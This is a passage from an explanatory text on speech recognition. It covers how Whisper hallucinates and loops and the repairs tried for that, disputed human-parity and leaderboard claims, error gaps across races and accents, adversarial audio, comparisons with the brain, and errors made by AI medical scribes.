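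Loops seem to have a more specific mechanism. Each decoder layer has a cross-attention block, which takes information from the encoder's output. For each new piece of text, the block gives a weight to each of the encoder's 1,500 time positions and takes a weighted sum of their activations. Normally the largest weights move along the recording as the transcript grows. If they stay on "hey", the decoder receives the same sound again with nearly the same text, so it is likely to choose the same word, and each repetition makes another more likely.

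Glazer and colleagues tested this on 102 Japanese and English recordings that tend to make Whisper loop. In each of the decoder's 32 layers, they patched in activations from a clean recording or set the activations to zero. Patching the cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and patching layer 18 stopped another 13%. Changing the self-attention blocks, which take in the text so far, or the feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect. This contrast is good evidence that cross-attention matters, because it shows that not every disturbance stops the loops.

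Most of the effect in layer 18 came from one of the decoder's 640 attention heads. Changing this head alone reduced repetition by 78.1%. No whole number of recordings out of 102 gives that percentage, so it may refer to the amount of repetition. Glazer and colleagues also report that layer 23 and this head together accounted for 89% of the corrected examples, but 89% is the sum of 76% and 13%, which they present as shares of all cases, so it is unclear which total the 89% refers to.

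They appear to have found the most effective layers and head using the same recordings on which they report the results. They also give no WER for the corrected transcripts, so a patch that stops a loop could still leave the rest of the sentence wrong. In one example, the output of layer 18's cross-attention shrinks as a loop begins. They suggest that the loop starts because the decoder is getting less information from the audio, but the loop could equally be causing the shrinking.

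The head can't explain looping in general, because Whisper large-v3-turbo doesn't have it and loops more than large-v3. Turbo has only four decoder layers, so it has no layer 18 or 23. Zolkepli tested both models on 1,440 clips in which a sound or word occurs a known number of times. In its worst 5% of clips, turbo wrote at least 18 times as many repetitions as the recording contained. Large-v3 rarely wrote too many. The two models also tend to loop on different recordings. Turbo looped on only 17.2% of the clips Zolkepli had collected because large-v3 looped on them.

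### What probes can read during a hallucination

Whisper's decoder contains information that could prevent many hallucinations. Glazer and colleagues collected 400 clips of speech and 400 of non-speech, such as noises and music, concentrating on sounds that Whisper turns into coherent words. They trained linear probes on the decoder's activations at the end of each transcript. In layers 10 to 28, the probes separated speech from non-speech with 100% accuracy, although Whisper had written words for both.

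The probe may not show that Whisper detects the absence of speech and writes a sentence anyway, because by the end of a transcript the decoder's activations also reflect the text it has just written. The speech clips came from audiobooks and from volunteers reading sentences aloud, so the probe might only be distinguishing their transcripts from stock phrases. Recordings of people really saying "Thank you for watching" would be a better test, and Zolkepli's synthetic clips would be a good start. Even if the probe does detect speech, the decoder may not use that information when choosing words.

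A second probe, using layer 22, flagged bad transcripts of audiobooks with 93.4% accuracy. It achieved 88.1% on another collection, and a similar probe on Qwen2-Audio achieved 70.2% and 83.6%. Glazer and colleagues call it a hallucination detector, but they trained it to separate transcripts with no errors from those with the highest WER. Many of the high-WER transcripts may just contain misheard words. They also never tested the probe on the transcripts in between, which would be the hardest to classify.

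The reported sample sizes are also inconsistent. Glazer and colleagues say they combined 150 perfect transcripts with 200 bad ones to get 400, not 350, and tested on 30% of them. Nearly all the accuracies in their appendix are multiples of 1/90, which would fit a test set of 90 and a total of 300. In that case, the best probe made six mistakes in 90, and they chose it from probes on many layers by its score on those same 90 transcripts.

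Barański and colleagues provide a stricter test, because people had marked the hallucinations in their data. A similar probe on layer 21 of large-v3 was 87.1% accurate. Their figures imply that only about 15% of the test transcripts contained a hallucination, so a program that never flagged one would have been about 85% accurate. The probe missed half of the hallucinations, and over 40% of the transcripts it flagged had none. Combining three layers raised F1 only from 0.53 to 0.56.

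### Repairs and what they cost

Several repairs work by steering, which means shifting a network's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Aparin and colleagues steered the small version of Whisper through the features of a sparse autoencoder. They trained a classifier to find the 100 features most closely related to false detections of speech and changed the feature strengths f to

f + αs

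where s is −1 for features that make a false detection more likely, +1 for those that make it less likely, and 0 for all others. With α = 1, the rate of false detections fell from 37% to 11%, a reduction of 70%, while WER on audiobooks rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. With α = 3, false detections almost disappeared, but WER rose to 98.4%.

The steering study, from June 2026, applies the same idea to more data and a larger network. The hallucination rate fell from 72.63% to 14.11% for the small Whisper model and from 86.88% to 27.33% for large-v3. At this setting, large-v3's WER rose from 2.11% to 3.70% on clean audiobook recordings and from 4.02% to 7.58% on harder ones, though the summary describes the increase in WER as small. In Chinese, the character error rate rose from 9.29% to 59.92% on one test set. The team attributes this partly to the sparse autoencoder, which was not trained on Chinese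 speech.

The study also compares its results with those of *Calm-Whisper*, whose researchers looked for attention heads in the decoder that contribute most to hallucination. They first switched these heads off and then retrained them on noise with empty transcripts. The figures below are for large-v3, with hallucination rates on city noises and WER on clean audiobook recordings:

| Repair | Hallucination rate | WER |
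|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 2.1% |
| Decoder heads switched off | 24.1% | 3.6% |
| Decoder heads retrained | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Steering in the last encoder layer | 30.7% | 2.4% |
| Steering in two encoder layers | 19.9% | 3.7% |

Both steering studies measure success by Whisper's own filter scores. Steering could therefore succeed by making the software discard the text, even if the decoder would have written the same words. This still helps software that runs the filter, but might not help software without it.

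Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder instead. They compared its activations for noises that led to text with those for noises that didn't, and found a few directions in which the two groups differ most. Their repair subtracts the part of the activations that lies along these directions:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h holds the activations, the rows of B are the directions and α sets the strength. For large-v3, B contains four directions in layer 28. Across three sizes of Whisper and three collections of noises, the average hallucination rate fell from 31.31% to 2.44%. A gentler version, which acts only when Whisper already assigns some probability to there being no speech, lowered it to 3.74%. Even this version raised WER on audiobooks by 0.33 to 4.39 percentage points and rejected 0.41% to 9.97% of recordings that contained speech, depending on the network and test set.

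Zolkepli's best fine-tuned network wrote words on one of 42 silent clips, compared with 26 for the original network, and transcribed more of the stock phrases that were actually spoken. It still wrote words on 48% of the 4,421 other clips without speech. Its average character error rate across 58 languages also rose from 30.5% to 39.8%, and tests in English alone would have shown little of that increase.

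### Is a working repair an explanation?

An engineer can prevent much of the text that Whisper writes during silence by running a separate voice detector first and passing only the speech to Whisper. This doesn't explain why Whisper writes the text. Repairs inside the network are more informative, because they identify activations that can change the outcome. But they don't identify a single source, since changes to the last encoder layer, a late decoder layer and a few decoder attention heads have all reduced hallucination. Zolkepli found that fine-tuning the attention blocks alone had little effect, and that including the feed-forward blocks worked better in all 15 comparisons, provided the training data contained the spoken phrases. An unwanted sentence depends on a long chain of calculations, so changing one of them can prevent the sentence even if the fault began elsewhere.

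A better test of an explanation is whether it predicts something new. The explanation of Whisper's invented speaker names passed this test, because further training without speaker labels removed the names. The accounts for silence and noise predict stock phrases and fluent sentences in general, but not which clip will produce text or which phrase will appear. The account of loops based on layers 18 and 23 predicts nothing about turbo.

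Training two small recognisers from scratch would distinguish between the main possible causes better than another repair would. Both would learn from the same recordings, but for one of them the researchers would replace the transcript of every clip without speech with an empty one. If only the recogniser trained on the original transcripts wrote sentences during silence, the mismatched transcripts would be the cause. If both did, the researchers would have to look for the cause in the decoder or in how the encoder represents noise.

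## Why do recognisers fail on speech that people find easy?

On standard English test recordings, the best recognisers now make about one error in 18 words. Companies have described such scores as human-level since 2016. But error rates can be several times higher on other speech that people follow easily, so a network can match human accuracy on a test without processing speech the way people do.

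### What "human parity" measured

Microsoft researchers were the first to announce that a recogniser could transcribe telephone conversations as accurately as people. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) tested their system on two sets of calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss a set topic, while in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Researchers had long quoted 4% as the human WER, but Xiong and colleagues could trace that figure only to a personal communication, so they measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent weekly batches of recordings to a transcription company, where one person typed a transcript and a second corrected it. The team added the test calls to one of these batches without comment.

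Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought the resulting human error rates looked high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they had three people transcribe the same calls independently. IBM's contractor chose these transcribers for the quality of their past work. The transcribers listened to the audio three or four times, and a fourth person checked the transcripts.

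| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Transcribers, as Microsoft measured them | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Best transcriber, as IBM measured them | 5.1% | 6.8% |

On Switchboard, Microsoft's system beat the transcribers by 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 words out of 21,400. On CallHome, the two human error rates differ by 4.5 points, far more than the two systems' error rates do. IBM's best transcriber left out far fewer words, so much of the difference probably comes from how carefully people worked. Microsoft's system matched professionals doing routine transcription, but neither system came close to a careful listener on CallHome's family conversations.

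Even the Switchboard comparison favoured the machines. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. CallHome recordings made up only 15 of the roughly 1,975 hours that IBM used for training. The error rate of IBM's system was nearly twice as high on CallHome as on Switchboard, while the error rate of IBM's best human transcriber was a third higher.

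### Small differences at the top of a leaderboard

Developers now compare recognisers on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking that researchers at Hugging Face and several other organisations maintain. An updated version of the paper describing it, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), gives results for 86 systems as of 27 March 2026. The main English ranking averages WER over eight test sets, including audiobooks, meetings, earnings calls and speeches in the European Parliament. Cohere Labs Transcribe came first with 5.42%, and the tenth system had 6.05%, or about six more errors per thousand words. Whisper large-v3 had 7.44%.

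Scores this close together suggest that the test is becoming saturated, with the best systems nearing the lowest error rate it can measure. Even careful listeners don't agree on every word. IBM's three transcribers still had error rates between 5.1% and 5.6% on Switchboard after the check. Srivastav and colleagues give no human error rate for the leaderboard's test sets, so it is hard to say how much the systems can still improve.

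The leaderboard also gives each test set equal weight in the average, so a wrong word in the three hours of TED talks affects the average about 30 times as much as one in the 100 hours of financial meetings.

YongKyung Oh's position paper *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) proposes some simple checks for rankings of this kind. Let δ be the difference between two models' error rates on one test set. The first check is an effect size,

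d = (average of δ) / (standard deviation of δ)

which should be above 0.2. The better model should also win on more than 60% of the test sets, and the order should survive the removal of up to a fifth of them.

Suppose recogniser A beats recogniser B by 2 percentage points on meetings but loses by 0.2 points on each of the other seven sets. A's average is better by 0.075 points, more than the 0.05 points separating first and second place on the leaderboard. But d is only about 0.1, A wins on one set out of eight, and removing that set reverses the order. Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards in fields ranging from language models to audio, and more than half of the comparisons between leading models failed at least one. Failing a check doesn't make a ranking wrong, since a narrow win can still be real, but first place is often weak evidence of which system will do better on someone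 else's recordings.

Recognisers can rank differently on longer recordings. Nvidia's Canary Qwen ranked fourth on short recordings, with a word error rate (WER) nearly two percentage points lower than Whisper large-v3's. On recordings longer than 30 seconds, both had a WER of 11.2%.

A system can also get a low error rate because test recordings leaked into its training data. Srivastav and colleagues say they can't rule this out. They use several test sets so that a suspiciously good result on one stands out, and each ranking includes at least one set whose licence forbids commercial use, which should discourage companies from training on it. Neither precaution would catch a leak that improved every score a little. Leaks can also be partial. In Switchboard, the training data excluded the test calls but included other recordings of most of the speakers.

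Outsiders are unlikely to find leaks in the largest training collections. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser trained on tens of millions of hours of speech. One stage used about 20 million hours, roughly 30 times as much as the original Whisper. Alibaba reports the best results so far on several Chinese and English test sets. It also says that turning benchmark scores into practical usefulness remains difficult, particularly with regional dialects, new names and specialist terms, long recordings and hesitant speech.

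### Black and white speakers

An average can also hide large differences between speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known evidence. It tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using 2,141 excerpts from each group, matched for speaker age, speaker gender and excerpt length.

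The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Black men had the highest average, at 41%. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest error rates, but it still averaged 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. The gap looks even wider when we compare how many transcripts were usable. The error rate was above 50% in 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

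Koenecke and colleagues tried to work out whether the recognisers had trouble with the words or with the sound. Unfamiliar vocabulary wasn't the problem, since about 98 to 99% of the words that each group spoke appeared somewhere in the recognisers' output. To test whether Black speakers' sentences were harder to predict, the team used a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word, given the words before it)

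The recognisers' own language models were secret, so the team used three public ones and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words. One of them, GPT-2, had a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor", which follows a rule of African American English, and only 67 for "he's a pastor". Overall, however, its perplexity was lower for the Black speakers (45) than for the white speakers (55). The Black speakers had used fewer different words, which makes text easier to predict.

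The team then found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. With the wording held constant, Microsoft's WER was 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers, and Apple's was 28% and 12%. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the recognisers had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm.

The recordings could also contribute. All the white speakers lived in California, and all the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States. Interviewers in Princeville, North Carolina, used cassette tapes, while those at the other sites used digital recorders. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) attributes the high error rates in the same collection of interviews with Black speakers partly to dialect and partly to recording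 quality. Poor recordings would have affected the matched phrases too, so comparing those phrases can't separate the two causes.

Other results suggest that dialect also matters. A linguist counted features of African American English in 150 excerpts, and the error rate rose with the number of features per word. Speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. In Washington, DC, where interviewers recorded digitally, as in Rochester, speakers used nearly twice as many, and the median was 31%. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares four ethnic groups within a single region, the Pacific Northwest, and also ties errors to particular features of pronunciation.

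These gaps also appear outside the commercial systems of 2020. The review *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) describes higher error rates for these speakers as a consistent finding. *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on AI note-taking for nurses, cites a test on conversations between home health care nurses and their patients, in which Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and two Amazon systems all did significantly worse for Black patients than for white patients.

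### Accents and languages the tests leave out

Newer recognisers haven't reliably closed the gaps between accents either. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. For each set, they compared the accent with the highest average WER against a standard American or British accent. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap in WER ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish speakers to 26 for Vietnamese speakers of English.

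The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, it widened again with each of the last few releases and returned to its average. The study could easily have missed a slow improvement in the other six, because with only 16 systems, the correlation between release date and gap has to reach about 0.5 to be significant.

New systems can also be much worse than older ones for some speakers. On one list of simple sentences from a hearing test, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher than a version of Whisper released before it for speakers whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda. Metzger and colleagues averaged the increases in WER over every case in which a later system did worse than an earlier one. On the same list, the average was 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 for mainstream American speakers.

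They blame the choice of tests. Of the 61 evaluations on English test sets in the developers' own reports on these systems, only 12 used a set designed to include several accents. A developer who tests mostly on American speech will notice if a new system gets worse at it, but may not notice the same problem with other accents. Part of the contrast arises because the team selected the accent with the highest error rate in each set. MMS was also designed to cover more than 1,000 languages, so accuracy in English wasn't its main purpose.

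Metzger and colleagues give no human error rates, and some listeners would also struggle with an unfamiliar accent. But in most of these recordings, people read sentences aloud, which should be easier to follow than a telephone call between relatives.

Speech disorders also cause difficulties for recognisers. *Careless Whisper* found that Whisper invented text somewhat more often for speakers with aphasia than for a control group, but that comparison doesn't measure how many of the speakers' actual words Whisper got wrong.

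The failures are larger still for languages with little or no training data. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (Diallo, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 recognisers on an hour of Bambara, a language of Mali. In the recording, one man reads the country's constitution in a studio with almost no background noise. The lowest WER was 46.76%. All five versions of Whisper had WERs above 100%, and some of their output was in Arabic script, though the reference transcripts use the Latin alphabet.

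WER makes the better systems look worse than they are. Bambara joins words into long compounds, and a recogniser that puts a space in the middle of one gets two word errors for a single wrong character. On one test sentence, one system had a WER of 85.7% but a character error rate (CER) of 5.9%. The best CER on the whole test was 13%, and a reader who knows Bambara could probably make sense of much of that system's output, although Diallo and colleagues consider none of the systems ready for use.

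### Missing recordings or the wrong cues?

The usual explanation for all these gaps is a lack of training data. Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause is too few recordings of Black speakers, though the companies' training data wasn't public. The Bambara results fit this explanation well. Whisper had no Bambara in its training data, while Meta's multilingual recognisers had a little, and their error rates were between 61% and 79%. A network with 114 million parameters that researchers had trained for Bambara had an error rate of 48.3%, much lower than that of a Meta model about 60 times its size. Larger models do better on many languages with little data, but size didn't make up for the shortage here.

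The way companies clean their data could make a shortage worse. In one training stage, Alibaba had a second recogniser transcribe the recordings and discarded those with an error rate above 30%. This removes bad transcripts, but it could also remove speakers whom the second recogniser transcribes poorly. At 2020 error rates, even a looser limit of 50% would have discarded 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers. Alibaba's filter uses a newer recogniser, so its effect may be much smaller.

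Another explanation is that networks learn cues that work for the voices in their training data but not for others. People usually adjust to an unfamiliar accent after hearing a little of it, without seeing a transcript. A recogniser's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, so it depends on the cues it learned in training.

Both explanations can be true. A shortage of recordings explains why a recogniser makes more errors with one group than another, but not why a network needs recordings of every group. Yu and colleagues' network had the same weakness with telephone speech.

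Some of the learned features clearly do carry over. MMS transcribed Bambara with a character error rate of 14.7% after very little training on the language, so it must have used much of what it had learned about sounds from other languages. Whisper's decoder might also use the accent information in the encoder, for example to interpret an ambiguous vowel differently for a Welsh speaker than for an Indian one.

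### Reversed, interrupted and speeded-up speech

Comparing speakers can't easily separate these explanations, because accents, recordings and training data vary together. Researchers have more control when they damage a recording in a precise way and give it to both people and networks.

Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2023), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, ran several classic listening experiments on recognisers. They cut speech into short pieces and shuffled or reversed the sound within each piece, or replaced some pieces with noise or silence. People can still follow speech if the reversed pieces last only a few hundredths of a second, but they stop understanding it as the pieces get longer. The networks reproduced several such patterns, so they resembled people in more than their accuracy on undamaged speech.

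But none of the networks reproduced one human result. People struggle to understand speech played at about three times its normal speed, but they understand much more of it if an experimenter cuts it into pieces and inserts short silences between them. The silences contain no information about the words, so listeners must benefit from the timing, perhaps because the pieces arrive at a more natural rate. Training on more recordings of new speakers wouldn't obviously fix the networks' failure, since people understand the interrupted speech without having grown up with it.

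### Sounds that only a network recognises

A recogniser has to ignore many differences between voices. Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether networks ignore the same differences as people. They ran a recording x through a network and saved the activations h(x) of one layer. Starting from noise, they then adjusted a new sound x′ by gradient descent to minimise

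‖h(x′) − h(x)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two sets of activations. Once this distance is close to zero, all the later layers receive nearly the same input for both sounds, so the network recognises the same word in both. They called such sounds metamers, after the term for physically different colours that look identical.

People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers. Those made from late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people, even though the network treated them as ordinary words. The late layers had apparently discarded differences that people need to recognise speech. Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, so each network must ignore some differences unnecessarily for the task. Changes to the training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still did worse than the network.

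### Small changes that alter the transcript

The opposite failure also occurs, in which two recordings sound the same to people but the network transcribes them differently. The calculation that gives the slope of the loss for each parameter during training can also give the slope gᵢ for each number in the recording. If each of these numbers changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by approximately

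Σ gᵢ δᵢ

Random noise has little effect on this sum because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If every change instead has the sign that raises the loss, all the terms add up. For n numbers with slopes of equal size, the total is about √n times the typical effect of random changes of the same size. A two-second recording has 32,000 numbers, so the factor is about 180. A change can therefore be nearly inaudible and still alter the transcript.

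The layers of Yu and colleagues' network shrank small changes on average, but deliberately chosen changes can exploit the directions in which they grow.

Carlini and Wagner demonstrated such altered recordings on the DeepSpeech recogniser in 2018. Olivier and Raj later did the same with Whisper, whose tolerance of ordinary background noise gave it little protection. The effect has therefore persisted through at least one major change in design and a large increase in training data. The studies of damaged speech and metamers, both from 2023, predate the systems now at the top of the leaderboard. A recogniser built on a large language model might reconstruct more of a damaged sentence from its context, but that wouldn't show that it processes the sound more as people do.

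### Do networks resemble the brain?

Brain recordings seem to suggest the opposite. Wingfield, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks*, played 400 spoken English words to 16 people while measuring their brains' magnetic and electrical activity. They gave the same words to a network that served as the sound model of an older type of recogniser, which they had trained on 200 hours of BBC television.

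Nobody knows which number in a network would correspond to which patch of brain, so the team compared patterns of similarity instead. For each pair of words i and j, they calculated

D(i, j) = 1 − r(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where r is the correlation between the network's activations for the two words. With 400 words, this gives 79,800 distances. They calculated the same distances from the brain activity in each small area and then measured how similarly the two lists ranked the pairs. If the network and a brain area both treat "talk" as close to "walk" and far from "jumped", the lists will agree. They also shifted the brain data by up to a quarter of a second, since a sound takes time to affect the cortex.

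The network's input, the sound's basic frequency content, matched activity in an area towards the back of the auditory region within the first 70 milliseconds. Most of the hidden layers matched activity in an area further forward, most widely at about 170 milliseconds. Wingfield and colleagues see a rough hierarchy in which both the brain and the network move from simple acoustic properties to speech sounds.

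The match has limits. Neither the fifth layer nor the output layer, which identifies speech sounds, significantly matched the left side of the brain. The input, which involves no learning, also matched the later area to some extent. Wingfield and colleagues say it is hard to separate the effects of acoustic and phonetic properties because they go together in speech. The team then moved a narrow layer of the network to the position where the match had been weakest, and the recogniser improved. This might mean the brain is a useful guide for engineers, though the team notes that others had arrived at similar designs independently.

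A study of newer networks found similar correlations. Aparin and colleagues used the electrical brain activity of 19 people who had listened to audiobooks, and compared it with the features that their sparse autoencoders had found in Whisper and HuBERT. They modelled the signal r at time t as

r(t) = Σ w(τ) s(t − τ) + ε(t)

where s is the strength of one feature, ε is whatever the model doesn't explain, and the weights w(τ) show how strongly the feature is related to brain activity after a delay of τ. For some features, the weights differed significantly from zero at delays of up to half a second. Many of these features respond to particular vowels.

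This evidence is limited because the analysis covers a single electrode and a simple linear relationship. Vowels are also the loudest sounds in speech, and brain activity follows changes in loudness, so a network feature that responds to vowels could correlate with the electrode's signal even if the brain and the network process vowels quite differently.

### How both results can be true

A statistically significant correlation can still be small. It shows that two systems have something in common, but any two systems that process the same speech probably share a good deal, because both respond to the structure of the sound.

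The correlations also come from ordinary speech, where different cues usually occur together. A listener might distinguish "s" from "f" by both the hiss and the start of the next vowel, while a network uses only the hiss. In clear recordings, both would treat "s" sounds as similar to each other and different from "f" sounds, so their distances would agree closely. On a telephone line that removes much of the hiss, the listener could still use the vowel, but the network would have almost no cue left. Damaged speech and metamers separate cues that normally occur together, so they can expose differences that 400 clearly spoken words can't.

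Feather and colleagues found direct evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things. A network's accuracy in predicting brain responses was a poor guide to whether people could recognise its metamers.

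## Can a system nobody can fully explain be trusted?

One of the most serious uses of speech recognition is the AI scribe, which records a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. Typically a recogniser turns the conversation into text and a language model then summarises it, so a wrong drug name in the note may come from either step. Doctors like scribes because they save typing. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, cite an evaluation by England's National Health Service (NHS) of more than 17,000 patient encounters, which found that scribes saved two to three minutes per consultation. The two doctors accept the figures but doubt that they measure what matters.

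### Twenty vendors and two recordings

Supply Ontario, a purchasing agency of the Canadian province, keeps a list of approved scribes that health-care providers can buy. To choose them, it sent every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, reviews their comments on the 20 vendors that won approval. All 20 had made mistakes:

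- Nine invented information. Some notes included blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and some said that the doctor had found no masses, which the recordings didn't cover.
- Twelve named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

Some of the drug errors may be mishearings, since drug names are rare words and many sound alike. An invented blood test more probably comes from the summarising step. The evaluators judged finished notes, so their comments don't show how many of the errors came from the recogniser.

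These purchasing tests used two simulated conversations, so they can't show how often a scribe makes mistakes in a clinic, where a doctor can also correct the draft. The results may even overstate the scribes' accuracy. Vendors ran the recordings on their own premises and sent in the notes afterwards, so, as the auditor points out, they could have processed each recording several times, though they had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes.

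Accuracy also counted for little in the choice of vendor. It was worth at most 20 of 530 points, while a presence in Ontario was worth up to 159. A vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any criterion, so one that scored zero on accuracy, bias controls and system security could still have passed with up to 437. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give these criteria more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored requirements were appropriate in combination. It agreed to set minimum scores in future and to ask vendors for the results of bias tests.

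A working group at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research organisation, called the inaccuracies "a manageable risk" as long as buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. Ontario's doctors have guidelines on reviewing the notes, but the province didn't require scribes to make doctors confirm that they had.

### A missing word in a patient's record

In England, much of the evidence comes from patients. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by the official patient watchdog Healthwatch England, draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that people volunteered. Several patients reported noticing errors that a professional had missed. One of them, who works in health care, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, the scribe had dropped the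 word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis.

Word error rate (WER) would count this as a single deletion, just like the missing "no" in "take no aspirin today". "Null" is unusual in that phrase, and a network that relies on familiar wording might easily drop it, but without the recording and the transcript nobody can tell which step dropped it. The Next Web describes another case that is harder to blame on mishearing. A scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

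Forty-four volunteered stories can't show how often scribes make mistakes. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes.

Two weeks after Healthwatch England published its findings, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decided that most scribes fall outside its rules. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest billing and record codes for a clinician to check. It is a medical device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments. The MHRA judges intent by what the maker says about the product, including in advertising. It gives the example of two scribes with identical functions, one of which counts as a device only because its maker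 claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

The Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products could face different rules because they are marketed differently, and that a summary used to inform a diagnosis supports a decision, whatever its maker calls it. The trade association techUK defends the guidance in *Ambient voice technology regulation*, arguing that a scribe shouldn't have to meet the same requirements as software that interprets medical scans, and that NHS buyers can still insist on device certification. The MHRA's exemption relies heavily on the clinician who checks the draft, but doctors and patient advocates quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* complain that nobody has trained doctors to assess these products.

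### One note in three, or nearly all of them

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, putting 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collecting 565 notes. The team wrote 40 of the consultations. The rest were recordings, including 57 of British doctors speaking with actors playing patients. AI models searched the notes for errors, and models from different companies then tried to refute each error in two further reviews. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the team, who didn't know which findings had survived, upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12.

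Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the scribes also described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls. Access to patient records, which none of the scribes had, might have prevented some mistakes. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. One scribe received written transcripts instead of sound, so none of its errors can be recognition errors.

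Fox and colleagues then varied the instructions for the reviewing model while keeping the notes, the model and its settings the same. The model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A claim that a scribe makes errors in a third of its notes therefore means little without a definition of what counts as an error.

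The same applies to comparisons with people. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor that found invented content in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes. They suspect the standard was harsh, since a fifth of physicians' notes failed it. In a separate comparison, 30 raters who didn't know who had written the notes scored those by 11 scribes lower than those by humans on every aspect of quality.

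### Is tested reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has long depended on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. London thinks insisting on explanations can do harm, because convincing theories have often led doctors to treatments that didn't work. In his view, careful testing for a specific use is a better basis for trust.

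Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a related position in 2021, that people can justifiably trust an opaque system if it comes from a reliable process. They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable: checks on the software and its results, tests under altered conditions, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They add that a doctor needs more than a reliable output to decide how to act.

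How much testing would that take? Suppose a scribe gets n test consultations in a row right. If its true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

A perfect score on Ontario's two recordings would rule out only failure rates above 78%. A perfect score on 142 consultations would rule out rates above 2.1%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% would take a perfect score on about 3,000.

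This guarantee assumes that the consultations are independent and that future ones come from the same source as the test, an assumption it shares with the countable hypothesis bound. Under distribution shift it can fail badly. Let e be the error rate on the kinds of consultation in the test, and let s be the share of consultations in use that are of some other kind. The error rate in use can then be anywhere from

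(1 − s)e to (1 − s)e + s

With e at 1% and s at 10%, the range is 0.9% to 10.9%, and a bigger test of the same kind wouldn't narrow it. *One note in three* shows that such differences are realistic. The same three scribes made errors in 43.4% of notes on the British consultations, 28.3% on the American ones and 13.5% on the smallest group of scenarios, whose writer didn't know the team was planting traps in the others.

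Tests can still help buyers choose between products. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can test a language model in every situation it might meet, and that the company's models behaved differently in use than in comparable tests. But models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in use. Rankings may therefore hold in new settings even when error rates change, although the ranking of speech recognisers sometimes changes on longer recordings.

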